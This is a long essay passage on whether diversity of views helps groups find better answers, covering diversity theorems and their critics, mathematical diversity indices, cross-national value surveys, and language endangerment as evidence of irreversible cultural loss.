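In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson reproduced this result but denied that it had much to do with diversity. She also argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Suppose each face of a die stands for a different solver, and solver 1 is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the fifty best solvers are kept, that group will almost certainly be fifty copies of solver 1, which do no better than one copy. The random group wins because it contains the best solver and the other five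 as well. Page had applied the theorem to hiring, advising employers not to rank applicants by ability alone. Thompson replied that it would apply only to an employer who could clone the applicants. She also showed that the theorem was false as first published, because it left out the condition that there are no ties.

Romaniega reaches the same verdict and proves a version of the theorem without probability theory. He objects that the assumptions would make a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao no better at an open problem than one, although real people would divide up the work. The assumptions also imply that a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the right answer. Romaniega then replaces them with assumptions he considers more realistic, which exclude clones, and proves that ability trumps diversity. The two theorems don't contradict each other, since they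 start from different assumptions. A real committee can't use either theorem to decide whom to appoint until someone has checked which assumptions fit the committee's problem.

Thompson's objection to the simulation is weaker than her objection to the theorem. She built groups with the highest possible diversity and found that they did worse than the median random group, so she attributed the random groups' success to randomness rather than diversity. But she used Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which compares two solvers' lists of steps position by position. It therefore rates the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though solvers using them get stuck at the same points.

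Her own data suggest a better explanation. Three of her ten best solvers used the same steps (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. All ten used only 10 different step lengths between them, while the sample random group she printed used 19 of the possible 20. A group gets stuck only where none of its steps leads anywhere higher, so a group with more step lengths to try should get stuck less often. Holman and colleagues built groups that repeated step lengths as little as possible, and these did better on fully random problems than every other group, including the random ones.

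The same researchers found a more serious limit. When they split the ring in half, solvers' performance on the first half explained only about 1% of the variation on the second, so the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. Holman and colleagues then made nearby points more alike, so that a solver who did well in one place tended to do well elsewhere. With slight smoothing the random groups still won, but beyond a certain point the groups of top performers did. On these smoother problems, the best groups were often mostly top performers, with one or two random members.

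Larger groups and a wider choice of step lengths again favoured diversity, while in groups of three the top performers nearly always won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's work, concludes more pessimistically that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

### When people disagree about what is better

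In all of these simulations, everyone agrees about which states are better, but in moral inquiry people may disagree about that. In the four-state example, suppose solver 2 thinks that c is the best state and d is a disaster. Solver 1 moves the group from c to d, solver 2 moves it back, and they never settle. An outsider can tell that solver 1 is right by looking at the values in the table, but in a moral dispute those values are what people are arguing about.

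The model also assumes that any member who finds an improvement can move the whole group, a power enslaved people did not have. A society that ignores the members who find improvements stays stuck, however diverse it is.

Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, thought that people with different values can still help each other, up to a point. In *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (2018), he divides a moral perspective into six parts: standards, a way of revising them, categories for describing the world, the options under consideration, predictions of each option's results, and a way of combining these to rank the options. Ten reasonable positions on each part would produce a million reasonable perspectives. Even people who share every standard can disagree. If one person thinks an embryo has a soul and another thinks it is a clump of cells, the same rule against killing leads them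 to opposite conclusions about abortion.

This helps the case for diversity, because people who disagree about categories or predictions may still recognise the same improvement. Gaus adapts an example from Page in which a society uses markets, officials or votes to decide four matters: public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. At present, the society leaves public goods to officials and the rest to markets. A democratic socialist gives this society 50 out of 100 for justice. Her ideal, which scores 100, is to vote on everything except private goods.

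Voting on public goods would be a step towards her ideal, but if the rich dominated the vote, the score would fall to 40. Letting officials set incomes would raise the score to 60, but to her this looks like a step in the wrong direction. Another socialist with the same values might group the possible societies differently and see official control of incomes as a stage on the way to the ideal. He could then show her a route she had dismissed.

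Gaus criticises Hong and Page for assuming that people who organise the options differently will always agree on what each option is worth, since in moral and political life they may not. He also argues that the more someone's perspective differs from yours, the more likely they are to notice what you have missed, but the less likely you are to understand what they tell you. His example is a radical atheist who thinks an evangelical Christian belongs in an asylum, while the evangelical dismisses the atheist just as firmly. As Gaus explains in his reply to several critics, they may still learn from each other through intermediaries. The evangelical talks to a Catholic scientist, the Catholic to a broad-minded secular scientist, and the secular scientist to the atheist.

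That seems plausible for some insights. But each person in the chain has to find the idea worth repeating, and the secular scientist may not repeat an idea that makes sense only to people who believe in God. The values that differ most from the majority's may be the hardest to pass on this way, and they are also the most important to keep as a hedge.

Page accepts much of Gaus's argument, including that nobody can test how just an untried society would be the way an engineer can test a new wing. He suggests giving more weight to the judgement of people for whom a proposed change is small, and points out that a surprising proposal isn't always hard to assess. But he agrees that predicting the effects of wholesale social change is like predicting the effects of rewriting large parts of a genome. He adds that the more a society's institutions depend on each other, the more of them it may have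 to change at once to escape a bad arrangement, and the harder it becomes to foresee the result.

### Averaging different guesses

Another of Page's results, the diversity prediction theorem, concerns groups that estimate a number and take the average. It is an exact identity:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their guesses

Suppose three people guess that 14, 20 and 32 of every 100 prisoners will reoffend after a reform, and the true figure is 20. Their squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, which average 60. The mean guess is 22, and the variance around it is 56. The squared error of the mean guess is the average squared error minus the variance, or 60 − 56 = 4, which matches its error of 2.

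The group did far better than its average member, as it must whenever the guesses differ. It did worse than the person who guessed 20, but nobody could have known beforehand who that would be.

This identity does not show that more variety makes a group more accurate. If the second person had guessed 8 instead of 20, the variance would have risen from 56 to 104, but the average individual error would have risen from 60 to 108, and the group would still have missed by 2. Romaniega says that Page, in arguing for diversity, makes a mistake about how these two terms are related. Variety also does not remove a shared bias. If all three had guessed 12 higher, at 26, 32 and 44, the variance would still be 56, but the group would have missed by 14.

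This theorem can apply to a moral question only if the question has a true numerical answer and everyone is estimating the same number. Many factual questions within moral arguments qualify, such as how many people a policy would harm or how long an effect would last. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research which found that diversity matters more than individual ability for estimates like these, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical problems.

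There is no useful average of "yes" and "no" on whether an embryo is a person. People could average how confident they are that it is, if the question has a correct answer. But if three people in a slaveholding society were 5%, 10% and 15% confident that slavery was wrong, their average of 10% would still have been far too low.

### Settling too early

A group can also lose a good idea by agreeing too soon. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, showed this in 2010 with a model of scientists who choose between two methods and learn from their own results and their neighbours'. When everyone saw all the evidence, the community learned faster than communities with fewer connections, but an unlucky run of early results was more likely to make everyone abandon the better method. Nobody used it after that, so no new evidence could correct the mistake.

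A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an old practice works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows the second figure. One community tries the new practice ten times. It has a 17% chance of succeeding four times or fewer, and so looking worse than the old one. If everyone hears about this result and gives up, the better practice is lost. If three communities each run their own ten trials before hearing from the others, the chance that all three give up is about 0.5%.

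Stubbornness, like isolation, can keep a variety of methods in use. In Zollman's model, scientists who started with strong opinions kept testing an unpopular method for longer. But a community that was both stubborn and poorly connected could take far too long to agree. Variety was useful in this model while evidence was coming in, but not after the community had found the better method. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the point to group problem solving in general. Moral evidence arrives slowly and rarely settles anything, so moral variety could remain useful for generations.

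The way people are distributed also matters. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated people who differed either in ability or in knowledge. Mixing people of different abilities worked best throughout. But when people differed in knowledge, clustering similar people together worked better in the long run because it preserved more variety in the population.

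Clusters of like-minded people might keep unusual moral views alive in the same way. But Gaus thought it would be a mistake for people to divide into separate moral communities. His chain of intermediaries requires somebody to belong to, or at least talk to, more than one community.

### Which moral questions gain from variety

Someone setting up a commission on prison sentences should divide its work into several questions. Some are forecasts, such as how many people will reoffend, and for these the commission can collect each forecaster's estimate separately and average them. It should look for forecasters who use different data and methods, since ten people who have read the same report may all make the same mistake. If one forecaster has a long record of beating the average, the commission should give that person more weight.

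The search for a better sentencing system is closer to Hong and Page's problem, as long as the members broadly agree on what counts as better. Before choosing members, the commission could use Holman and colleagues' test to check whether people who did well on some past cases also did well on others. If they did, most members should be proven experts, with a few outsiders who approach the problem differently. If they didn't, it makes more sense to choose members for the range of their methods. Former prisoners and victims of crime may notice failures that lawyers miss, but this helps only if they have the power to get a proposal tested.

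Making the commission larger is not a safe substitute. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be better on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right, and most moral problems are like that.

When members disagree about the aims themselves, neither theorem gives any reason to expect that bringing them together will produce the right answer. Some may think that criminals deserve to suffer, for example, while others think that suffering is always bad. They can still find out how much of their dispute is about facts or categories. For what remains, the best available method is probably Mill's, which is to let different places try different systems, within limits that protect the people subject to them, and let those people report what it was like. One bad year should not end a trial, and someone outside each place should track the results.

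## Measuring diversity and deciding which differences count

Ten communities that descend from two founding traditions may hold only two independent views, so counting communities can badly overstate how well a society has hedged. A better measurement requires choosing what to count, which traits to compare, and how to combine the results into one number, and each of these choices can change the answer.

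We can measure diversity across persons, communities, states or AI models (a dozen chatbots built on one underlying model may have only one set of values). Suppose countries A and B have equal populations. In one world, everyone in A holds one value system and everyone in B holds another. In a second world, each country is split evenly between the two. If we count persons, both worlds have an effective number of two value systems. If we compare national averages, the countries differ only in the first world. *How to partition diversity* (2014) gives a general method for separating variety within groups from variety between them.

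A hedge can use diversity both between countries and within them. If each value system has its own country, with its own schools and courts, people can see how it works in practice, but nobody at home argues with the majority. If both countries are mixed, everybody meets the other view, but perhaps neither country ever tries either view in full.

The choice of traits matters just as much. Suppose a survey compares communities on 100 traits, of which 90 concern food, dress and music and 10 concern how to treat other people. Two communities that agree only on the moral traits come out 10% alike, while two that disagree only on those traits come out 90% alike. A planner who relied on these figures would protect both communities in the first pair and might let one in the second pair go, even though only the second pair differs morally, which is the difference that matters for a hedge against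 value error. Some customs express values, as a vegetarian's diet often does, so the planner has to find out why people keep a custom before leaving it out of the survey.

### Variety, balance and disparity

*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) divides diversity into variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the population divides among them, and disparity is how different the types are from each other. Twenty kinds of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. Balance can also outweigh disparity. An energy supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

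Before counting types, someone also has to judge disparity, or how different the types are from one another. "Renewable energy" can count as one type or half a dozen, depending on how different wind seems from hydropower, and "Christianity" could be one value system or several hundred.

The usual way to combine variety and balance is the Hill number, named after the ecologist Mark Hill. If the shares of the population are p₁, p₂ and so on, the Hill number of order q is

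D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

The order q determines how much rare types count. At q = 0, the result is the number of types. At q = 2, known as the Simpson version, it is 1 divided by the chance that two randomly chosen people hold the same value system. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1, the result approaches the exponential of Shannon entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess a random person's type.

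Suppose 97% of people hold one value system and three others are held by 1% each. The squared shares sum to 0.9412, so the Simpson effective number of value systems is 1/0.9412, or about 1.06. The Shannon effective number is about 1.18. By either measure, the society is close to a value monoculture, even though it contains four value systems.

Effective numbers are much easier to interpret than the raw indices they are calculated from, which Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* are not themselves diversities. If a world has 1,000 equally common value systems and loses 900 of them, the raw Simpson index (the chance that two random people hold different value systems) falls by less than 1%, from 0.999 to 0.99. Shannon entropy falls by a third, and the effective number falls by 90%.

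There is no agreed way to choose q. The mathematician Tom Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls it a "viewpoint parameter" that reflects how much importance we attach to rare species. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, complain that nobody has explained why a person should choose one value of q over another. Hedging does give a reason to choose a low q, because a rare view can be as good a reserve as a common one, provided it survives. A high q is better for measuring how often people meet someone who disagrees with them.

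These formulas use only shares, even at q = 0, but survival depends on absolute numbers. One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, while one per cent of a village of 300 is three. A minority's share can also change when its size doesn't. If the dominant group in the example grows from 97 million to 197 million and the others stay at a million each, the Simpson number drops from 1.06 to 1.03, although every alternative is still there. Nehring and Puppe distinguish this relative idea of diversity from an absolute one, in which adding something can never reduce the total. The absolute idea suits a hedge better, although a group whose share shrinks may also lose influence.

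### Adding similarity

Hill numbers treat any two types as having nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, point out that six species of barnacle then count as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Their solution is to give every pair of types a similarity Z between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). For each type i, they add up the shares of all the types, each multiplied by its similarity to i. They call the result, (Zp)ᵢ, the type's ordinariness, and the formula becomes

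D = (p₁(Zp)₁^(q−1) + p₂(Zp)₂^(q−1) + …)^(1/(1 − q))

If four value systems are each held by 25% of people, and any two of them are 80% alike, the ordinariness of each is 0.25 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.85. The effective number is 1/0.85, or about 1.18, whatever the value of q. Four equally popular value systems can therefore provide about as little diversity as one held by 97% of people and three held by 1% each.

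It also matters who resembles whom. The table keeps the shares at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% and changes only the similarities.

| Order q | No two alike | The three small ones 80% like each other, but unlike the large one | All four 80% alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.15 | 1.01 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.01 |
| 2 (Simpson) | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

On the Simpson version, a society with three unrelated alternatives to the dominant view scores almost the same as one whose alternatives are near copies of each other. At q = 0 the scores differ clearly, because the near copies together count as only slightly more than one alternative.

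Including similarity also makes the result depend less on how a census defines its categories. According to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), one standard requirement is that merging two identical species should leave diversity unchanged. Suppose two churches each have half the population, and one splits over who owns the buildings, with no change in anyone's values. The ordinary Simpson number rises from 2 to 2.67, but the version that includes similarity stays at 2.

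But the similarities may be partly arbitrary. When researchers start with distances, Leinster and Cobbold suggest converting each distance d into a similarity of e^(−ud), where the researcher chooses the constant u. For four equally common systems, each at distance 1 from the others, u = 0.22 gives an effective number of 1.17, and u = 1 gives 1.90. There is no established value of u for moral beliefs. Stirling doubts that any single index can be definitive and recommends varying the weights to see which conclusions survive. A claim that one society is more diverse than another deserves some trust if it holds for every reasonable choice, but very little if it holds for only one.

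### Counting what would be lost

Someone with a limited budget for preserving communities needs to know how much diversity would be lost if each one disappeared. *On Diversity* (Weitzman, 1992) calculates a collection's diversity from the distances between its members. In the simplest version, each new member adds its distance from the nearest member already included.

Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applied his theory of diversity to the world's fifteen species of crane, using differences in their DNA to measure the distances between them. After consulting specialists, he gave the whooping crane and the Siberian crane the same 35% chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years. But the whooping crane's nearest relative is 29 units away, while the Siberian crane's is 107. If the diversity lost with a species equals its distance from its nearest relative, losing the Siberian crane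 would remove nearly four times as much. Africa's two crowned cranes are 86 units from each other and at least 336 from every other species, so losing one would remove 86 units of diversity, but then losing the other would remove at least 336. Two small sects that share a rare moral outlook would be in a similar position.

The simple rule gives consistent answers only if the distances fit a branching family tree. Distances between species mostly do, but ideas constantly pass between value systems. In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) count features instead. Each feature has a weight, and a collection's diversity is the total weight of the features found in at least one member, with each feature counted only once.

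Suppose community A refuses to fight and owns property in common, B refuses to fight and eats no animals, and C owns property in common and eats no animals. If each feature has a weight of 1, C adds nothing, because A and B already cover all three. By Weitzman's simple rule C would add 1, because it has one feature that A lacks and one that B lacks. The feature count seems right here, unless we could learn something from common property and vegetarianism together that we couldn't learn from either alone. Then the combination counts as a separate feature. A feature could belong to any of 1,023 combinations of ten communities, so somebody has to decide beforehand which ones matter.

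Weitzman's work also led to an uncomfortable conclusion about spending, which Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) explains. If two species have survival chances of 99% and 1%, and the same money would raise either chance by one percentage point, Weitzman would spend it on the safe species. This is because the two species share some features, which disappear only if both die out. Making the safe species certain to survive raises the chance of keeping those features by 0.99 percentage points, while helping the endangered one raises it by only 0.01.

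Weitzman's advice to help the safer of two communities applies to value systems if they share something that nobody else has. If the majority also holds what they share, it is safe in any case, so only what is unique to each community should count, and helping the safer one no longer has an advantage.

### What value surveys record

All these formulas need data, and one widely used source is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Its best-known version lists ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with openness to change opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. People who rank tradition highly tend to rank stimulation low.

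*Exploring shifts in values among urban Senegalese* used such a survey and found that tradition, which covered family and religion, ranked first in both 2018 and 2022. Universalism, represented by concern for the environment, was already low in 2018 and was among the least preferred values by 2022. But Schwartz's theory holds that people everywhere recognise the same values but rank them differently, so a questionnaire based on it can detect unusual priorities and could easily miss a value that isn't on the list.

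The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and other topics since 1981. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to place countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. The 2023 version sorts countries into eight groups, according to *Cultural values and digital gap*. The countries in a group don't necessarily share a single value system, because each country's position averages many people's answers to many questions. Two countries close together on the map may disagree about something as important as euthanasia.

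*Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) measures cultural distance with a statistic adapted from population genetics. The statistic is the share of the total variation in answers that lies between two populations rather than within them, and it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose two countries are equally large, and 80% of people in one and 20% in the other approve of divorce. Across both countries, approval is 50%, and the variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each country, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The distance is (0.25 − 0.16)/0.25, or 0.36. If approval were 60% and 40%, the distance would be only 0.04, even though the two majorities would still disagree.

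Researchers often use this score to measure how far a country is from the United States, as *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?* does. That helps them judge whether findings about Americans apply elsewhere, but it doesn't measure the world's diversity, because two countries equally far from the United States may be nearly identical to each other or have almost nothing in common.

### Whether national values are drawing apart

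Jackson and Medvedev (2024) found that national averages moved apart between 1981 and 2022 on 27 of the 40 questions that the World Values Survey asked in all seven of its waves. They used answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, puts the overall rise in variation at 28%. Many social scientists had expected wealth, trade and mass media to make the world's values more alike.

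Countries diverged most on tolerance and obedience. Variation between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The survey has added countries over time, which could have produced a false trend, but Jackson and Medvedev also found divergence in a fixed set of 33 countries. In that set, the increase came between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no significant change in the following decade.

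This result is compatible with evidence that most countries are moving in the same direction. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an earlier finding that 39 of 53 countries moved towards more independent values between 1960 and 2011. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which covers 150 norms in 90 societies, also finds a common trend and continuing differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, so the gap between them grew by half.

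Talhelm suggests that modernisation gives people the means to act on values they already had. His evidence is mixed. Chinese provinces with a history of rice farming, which required villages to cooperate, tend to be more collectivist than wheat-growing ones. The correlation between rice farming and collectivism rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, but with only about 30 provinces, an increase of that size could be chance. In another of his examples, two places became more alike. The share of people in Hong Kong who said children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52%, while Canada's fell from 53% to 47%, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 5. Talhelm also accepts that modernisation has made birth rates lower and divorce more common in most places.

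The main difficulty for someone hedging against value error is that more variation between countries does not mean more value systems. Suppose four countries score 0, 33, 67 and 100 on some question, and later score 0, 0, 100 and 100. The standard deviation, which Jackson and Medvedev used to measure variation, rises by about a third, but the number of different positions falls from four to two. They also found that neighbouring countries were becoming more alike, so the world could be dividing into a few large blocs, each more uniform than before.

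National averages also hide how much people within a country disagree. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in this disagreement, which grew in some countries and shrank in others. In Japan, according to *General perception of the diversification of child-rearing environments in Japan*, 88% of people surveyed in 1992 agreed that a married couple should have children. By 2021, only 55% of men and 37% of women did. A national average would show this shift in opinion, but not that a near-consensus had given way to open disagreement.

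### Answers in someone else's terms

The way a survey asks its questions can also create or hide differences. *From happiness to meaning*, a review of research on well-being, finds that most standard questionnaires were developed with North American or Western European samples. People in different cultures also vary in how readily they agree with statements and how they use a scale, so a gap between two countries' scores may reflect these habits. Asking people to choose the most and least important of several values, as the Senegalese surveys did, reduces this problem because respondents can't rate every value as important.

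Translation causes a deeper problem. The same review says that existing scales poorly capture ideas such as African Ubuntu and Latin American buen vivir, which tie a person's well-being to the community or the natural world. *Relational Well‐Being in Non‐WEIRD Societies* makes a similar criticism from a Chinese perspective, arguing that common scales treat happiness as an individual's state of mind and may leave out its relational and moral side. If researchers ask everyone how satisfied they are with their own lives, they get comparable numbers from people who may not think satisfaction is what makes a life good.

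Changing a survey question can reveal differences in values that the usual question misses. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* draws on two datasets, covering 41 and 49 countries, in which people filled in a life-satisfaction questionnaire as they thought an ideal person would. The ideal level of satisfaction differed systematically between cultures. Two people who both rate their lives at 6 out of 10 might therefore hold different values, with one considering 6 a disappointment and the other considering it about right. Researchers who want to find unfamiliar values should hold open interviews in people's own language before writing the questionnaire.

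### Which differences are useful to a hedge

A difference is useful only if it changes what people do about something important. *Cultural and personal values interact to predict divorce*, for example, found that divorce was more likely in nations that emphasise personal autonomy, and among individuals who value self-direction, stimulation and hedonism. To test for such differences, a planner could ask members of each community whom they would imprison, whether they would fight in a war and what they owe to strangers or animals, and then check how they behave. If two communities give different reasons but act the same way on all of these questions, keeping both adds little protection against a mistake in how people treat each other.

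The community must also be likely to be right when the majority is wrong. If the majority and a minority each have a 20% chance of being wrong on some question, and their errors are independent, the minority will be right in 80% of the cases where the majority is wrong. If both learned their morals from the same sources, that figure might be only 10%, making the minority nearly useless as a hedge on that question. A high score for cultural distance doesn't show that errors are independent, since very different cultures practiced slavery. Nobody can observe these chances directly, but it helps to ask where members of the community learned their views and whether they have ever opposed the majority on something it later regretted.

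Living people also have to be able to pass the value system on. Stirling notes that measures of disparity alone can't distinguish a viable population from one about to die out. A sect with five elderly members and no converts adds as much to a count of types as one with 50,000 members and its own schools. The planner should therefore count teachers, children and recent converts as well as believers.

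Finally, the people who hold a view need some power to act on it or make others listen. One way to check this is to calculate the effective number of views twice, first using each view's share of the population and then its share of power. Suppose 40% of a society's people are enslaved and reject slavery, while the other 60% are free and accept it. The Simpson number is 1.92 by population, close to the maximum of 2 for two views, but it is 1 by votes if only the free people can vote.

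The right response to a community that fails one of these tests depends on which test it fails. If its values make no difference to conduct, or it makes the same errors as the majority, there is no reason to support it as a hedge, though its members keep all their rights. If it has a distinct and independent view but few young members or no influence, it may be the best candidate for support, since money, land or a seat on a public body could change that.

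## What the loss of languages shows about irreversible loss

Language loss is the best-documented case of cultural variety disappearing, because linguists keep registers of languages. Nobody keeps a register of value systems, so nobody knows how many have disappeared. If languages and values are alike in the relevant ways, we can use language loss to test the premise that some alternatives are impossible to rebuild.

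Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) reports that 3,193 of the world's 7,159 living languages, or 44%, are endangered. That figure includes many languages that some children still learn. *What do we know about the language extinction rate?* (Boissonneault and Hammarström, 2026) reports that parents have completely stopped passing on 1,164 languages, or about 16%, based on the 2025 edition of the catalogue Ethnologue. UNESCO's 2010 atlas implies a share of about 24%.

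The popular claim that a language dies every two weeks has a weak basis. Boissonneault and Hammarström trace it to the linguist Michael Krauss, who guessed in 1992 that 3,000 of 6,000 languages would disappear in the coming century. In 2000 David Crystal worked out that this would mean one death about every two weeks, and others then repeated his illustration as a measurement. Counts of languages known to have disappeared give four to nine a year instead of 26. These counts are probably too low, because some languages vanished before any linguist recorded them, and others may have vanished since they were last checked. More than half of Ethnologue's speaker figures date from before 2010.

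The loss since antiquity may be far larger. *The collapse of the 'Tower of Babel'* (Criado, 2026) reports a *Science* study estimating that the number of languages peaked between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, at roughly ten times today's total.

### Roads, schools and the forecast to 2100

*Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) compared 6,511 spoken languages, over 90% of the total, to find out what endangers them. The researchers ranked each language on a seven-level scale of endangerment and tested 51 possible predictors, including laws, incomes, climate and land use. Related or neighbouring languages often have similar levels of endangerment, so the model corrected for relatedness and proximity. The researchers chose predictors using part of the data and checked them on the rest. Their best model explains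 34% of the variation in endangerment.

Around the world, languages tend to be more endangered if they have few first-language speakers, border few other languages, are in areas with many roads, are in countries where people spend more years in school, or have endangered neighbours.

Languages that border many others are safer on average, and neither islands nor mountains offer any clear protection, so the result for roads does not mean that contact with outsiders kills languages. Bromham and colleagues think roads matter because they connect remote places to commerce and central government, and so to a dominant language that people need for work.

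Schooling predicts language endangerment much better than income does, which fits other evidence that schools teaching in a dominant language displace the local one. But the schooling figures are national averages, so they can't show that the best-educated speakers are the ones who switch. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* (Kik, Adamec and colleagues, 2021) surveyed students and found that skill in English and mathematics had no effect on how well they knew their indigenous language. The global model also leaves out massacres and the punishment of children for speaking their own language, because no consistent worldwide data exist.

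The forecast to 2100 relies mainly on speakers' ages. If children no longer learn a language, researchers can estimate when its last speakers will die. Bromham and colleagues assumed that languages children now learn reliably will stay safe. This makes the forecast cautious, but they also assumed that nobody will revive the others. They predict that the rate of loss will at least triple within 40 years and that at least 1,500 languages will lose their last speakers by the end of the century. This averages about 19 a year, which is well above the observed rate but below Crystal's figure. About 500 of these languages have little or no documentation, so they could disappear with almost no record.

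### How parents stop passing on a language

Papua New Guinea has about 840 languages, more than any other country. Its villagers traditionally spoke several neighbouring languages without giving up their own. Kik and colleagues surveyed 6,190 secondary-school students from 392 language groups and found that this arrangement is breaking down. The students reported that 91% of their parents spoke an indigenous language fluently, but only 58% said the same of themselves.

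The change usually begins at home. A couple from different language groups may speak Tok Pisin, the English-based common language, to each other and then to their children. Only 16% of mixed-language families in the survey used an indigenous language at home, compared with 38% of families whose parents shared one. Town life has a similar effect because it separates children from older relatives. The children may understand their grandparents' language without speaking it fluently, and many will choose partners from other language groups. In the survey, 65% of students had a best friend with a different first language. Kik and colleagues predict that only 26% of the next generation of students will be fluent in an indigenous language.

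Once children stop learning a language, its youngest fluent speakers are parents, then grandparents, until no fluent speakers are left. The language can disappear even if no one decided to abandon it.

Secondary-school students are more urban than other young people, so these figures exaggerate the national decline. For everyone aged 18 to 20, the researchers estimate fluency at about 74% now and 52% in the next generation. Because Papua New Guinea's population has nearly doubled since 1990, most of its languages have probably gained fluent speakers even as the fluent share fell, so speaker counts alone would not have shown the decline.

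The number of speakers is generally a poor guide to whether a language will survive. *Language endangerment* (Bromham, Bowern and Cabral, 2023) gives the example of Neko, which is stable because children learn it, even though only about 650 people in a single Papua New Guinean village speak it. Domari has more than 250,000 speakers across the Middle East and North Africa, but most of them are elderly, so the language is severely endangered.

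### Medicines and grammars

Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte (2021) tried to measure how much knowledge could disappear with languages. They compiled 12,495 medicinal uses of 3,597 plant species from 236 indigenous languages and found that over 75% of the uses were known in only one language, according to the University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge*. The regional figures come from a *Guardian* report quoted in *Knowledge of Medicinal Plants at Risk*, a post on the blog Languagehat. The last column is the product of the report's two percentages.

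| Region | Uses known in one language only | Share of those uses in threatened languages | Share of all recorded uses at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 73% | 86% | 63% |
| North-west Amazonia | 91% | 100% | 91% |
| New Guinea | 84% | 31% | 26% |

By contrast, fewer than 5% of the plant species were themselves threatened.

These figures cover only the plant uses that researchers have recorded, and a use may look unique only because researchers didn't ask neighbouring groups about it. *The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026) found that five cultures supplied 47% of the reports of plant use in Amazonia, while half of the region's Indigenous groups did not appear in the literature. The paper estimates that losing the threatened languages would remove 26% of the recorded knowledge, but calls this a worst case because the estimate assumes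 that the knowledge disappears with the language. The records also don't show whether the remedies work.

Readers of the Languagehat post questioned that assumption. One argued that when Etruscan died out in ancient Italy, herbalists would have taught the same remedies in Latin. Another pointed out that if a clinic starts handing out penicillin, grandchildren may stop listening to their grandmother's advice about plants, whatever language she gives it in.

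Kik and colleagues' survey suggests that some knowledge doesn't pass into the languages that replace indigenous ones. Students with weaker indigenous language skills recognised fewer birds and knew fewer plant uses, partly because the tests asked for indigenous names. But students who couldn't name any plant in an indigenous language could answer in Tok Pisin or English. They still knew some remedies, but much the same ones as everybody else. Most of the medicinal uses they gave involved just ten species, of which only two were native. The others included papaya and aloe vera.

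The loss looks different when measured by grammar. In *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity*, Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues (2023) recorded up to 195 grammatical features, such as word order and whether nouns have gender, for each of 2,430 languages. They mapped the languages by how similar their grammars were, then compared the area covered by all of them with the area that would remain without the threatened ones.

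If the threatened languages disappeared, the worldwide area on the map would shrink only moderately, because surviving languages elsewhere cover much of the same range. The area would fall to zero in north-east South America, northern Australia and the region from Alaska to Oregon, where every indigenous language is under threat, and by nearly half in several other regions, including Oceania. An effective number that accounts for similarity would also fall less than a simple count of languages. But the map shows only the outer limits of variety, so a language in the middle could disappear without changing the area, even though only five pairs of languages in the database had identical descriptions.

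### Archives and revivals

An archive can preserve a language's words, grammar, stories and recorded speech, which anyone who wants to revive the language later will need. But an archive contains only what somebody thought to record. In Papua New Guinea, 87% of languages have a writing system, but only 15% of those have even a limited dictionary. In Cámara-Leret and colleagues' Amazonian records, every culture whose language is extinct is only superficially documented.

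Even a good archive can't replace practice. A list may record that a leaf treats fever, but Kik and colleagues note that people often learn the details of local plants and animals during teenage years spent in the forest. Similarly, a written moral code may record that a community forgave debts but leave out how its members treated someone who kept borrowing, or how they raised their children to be willing to forgive.

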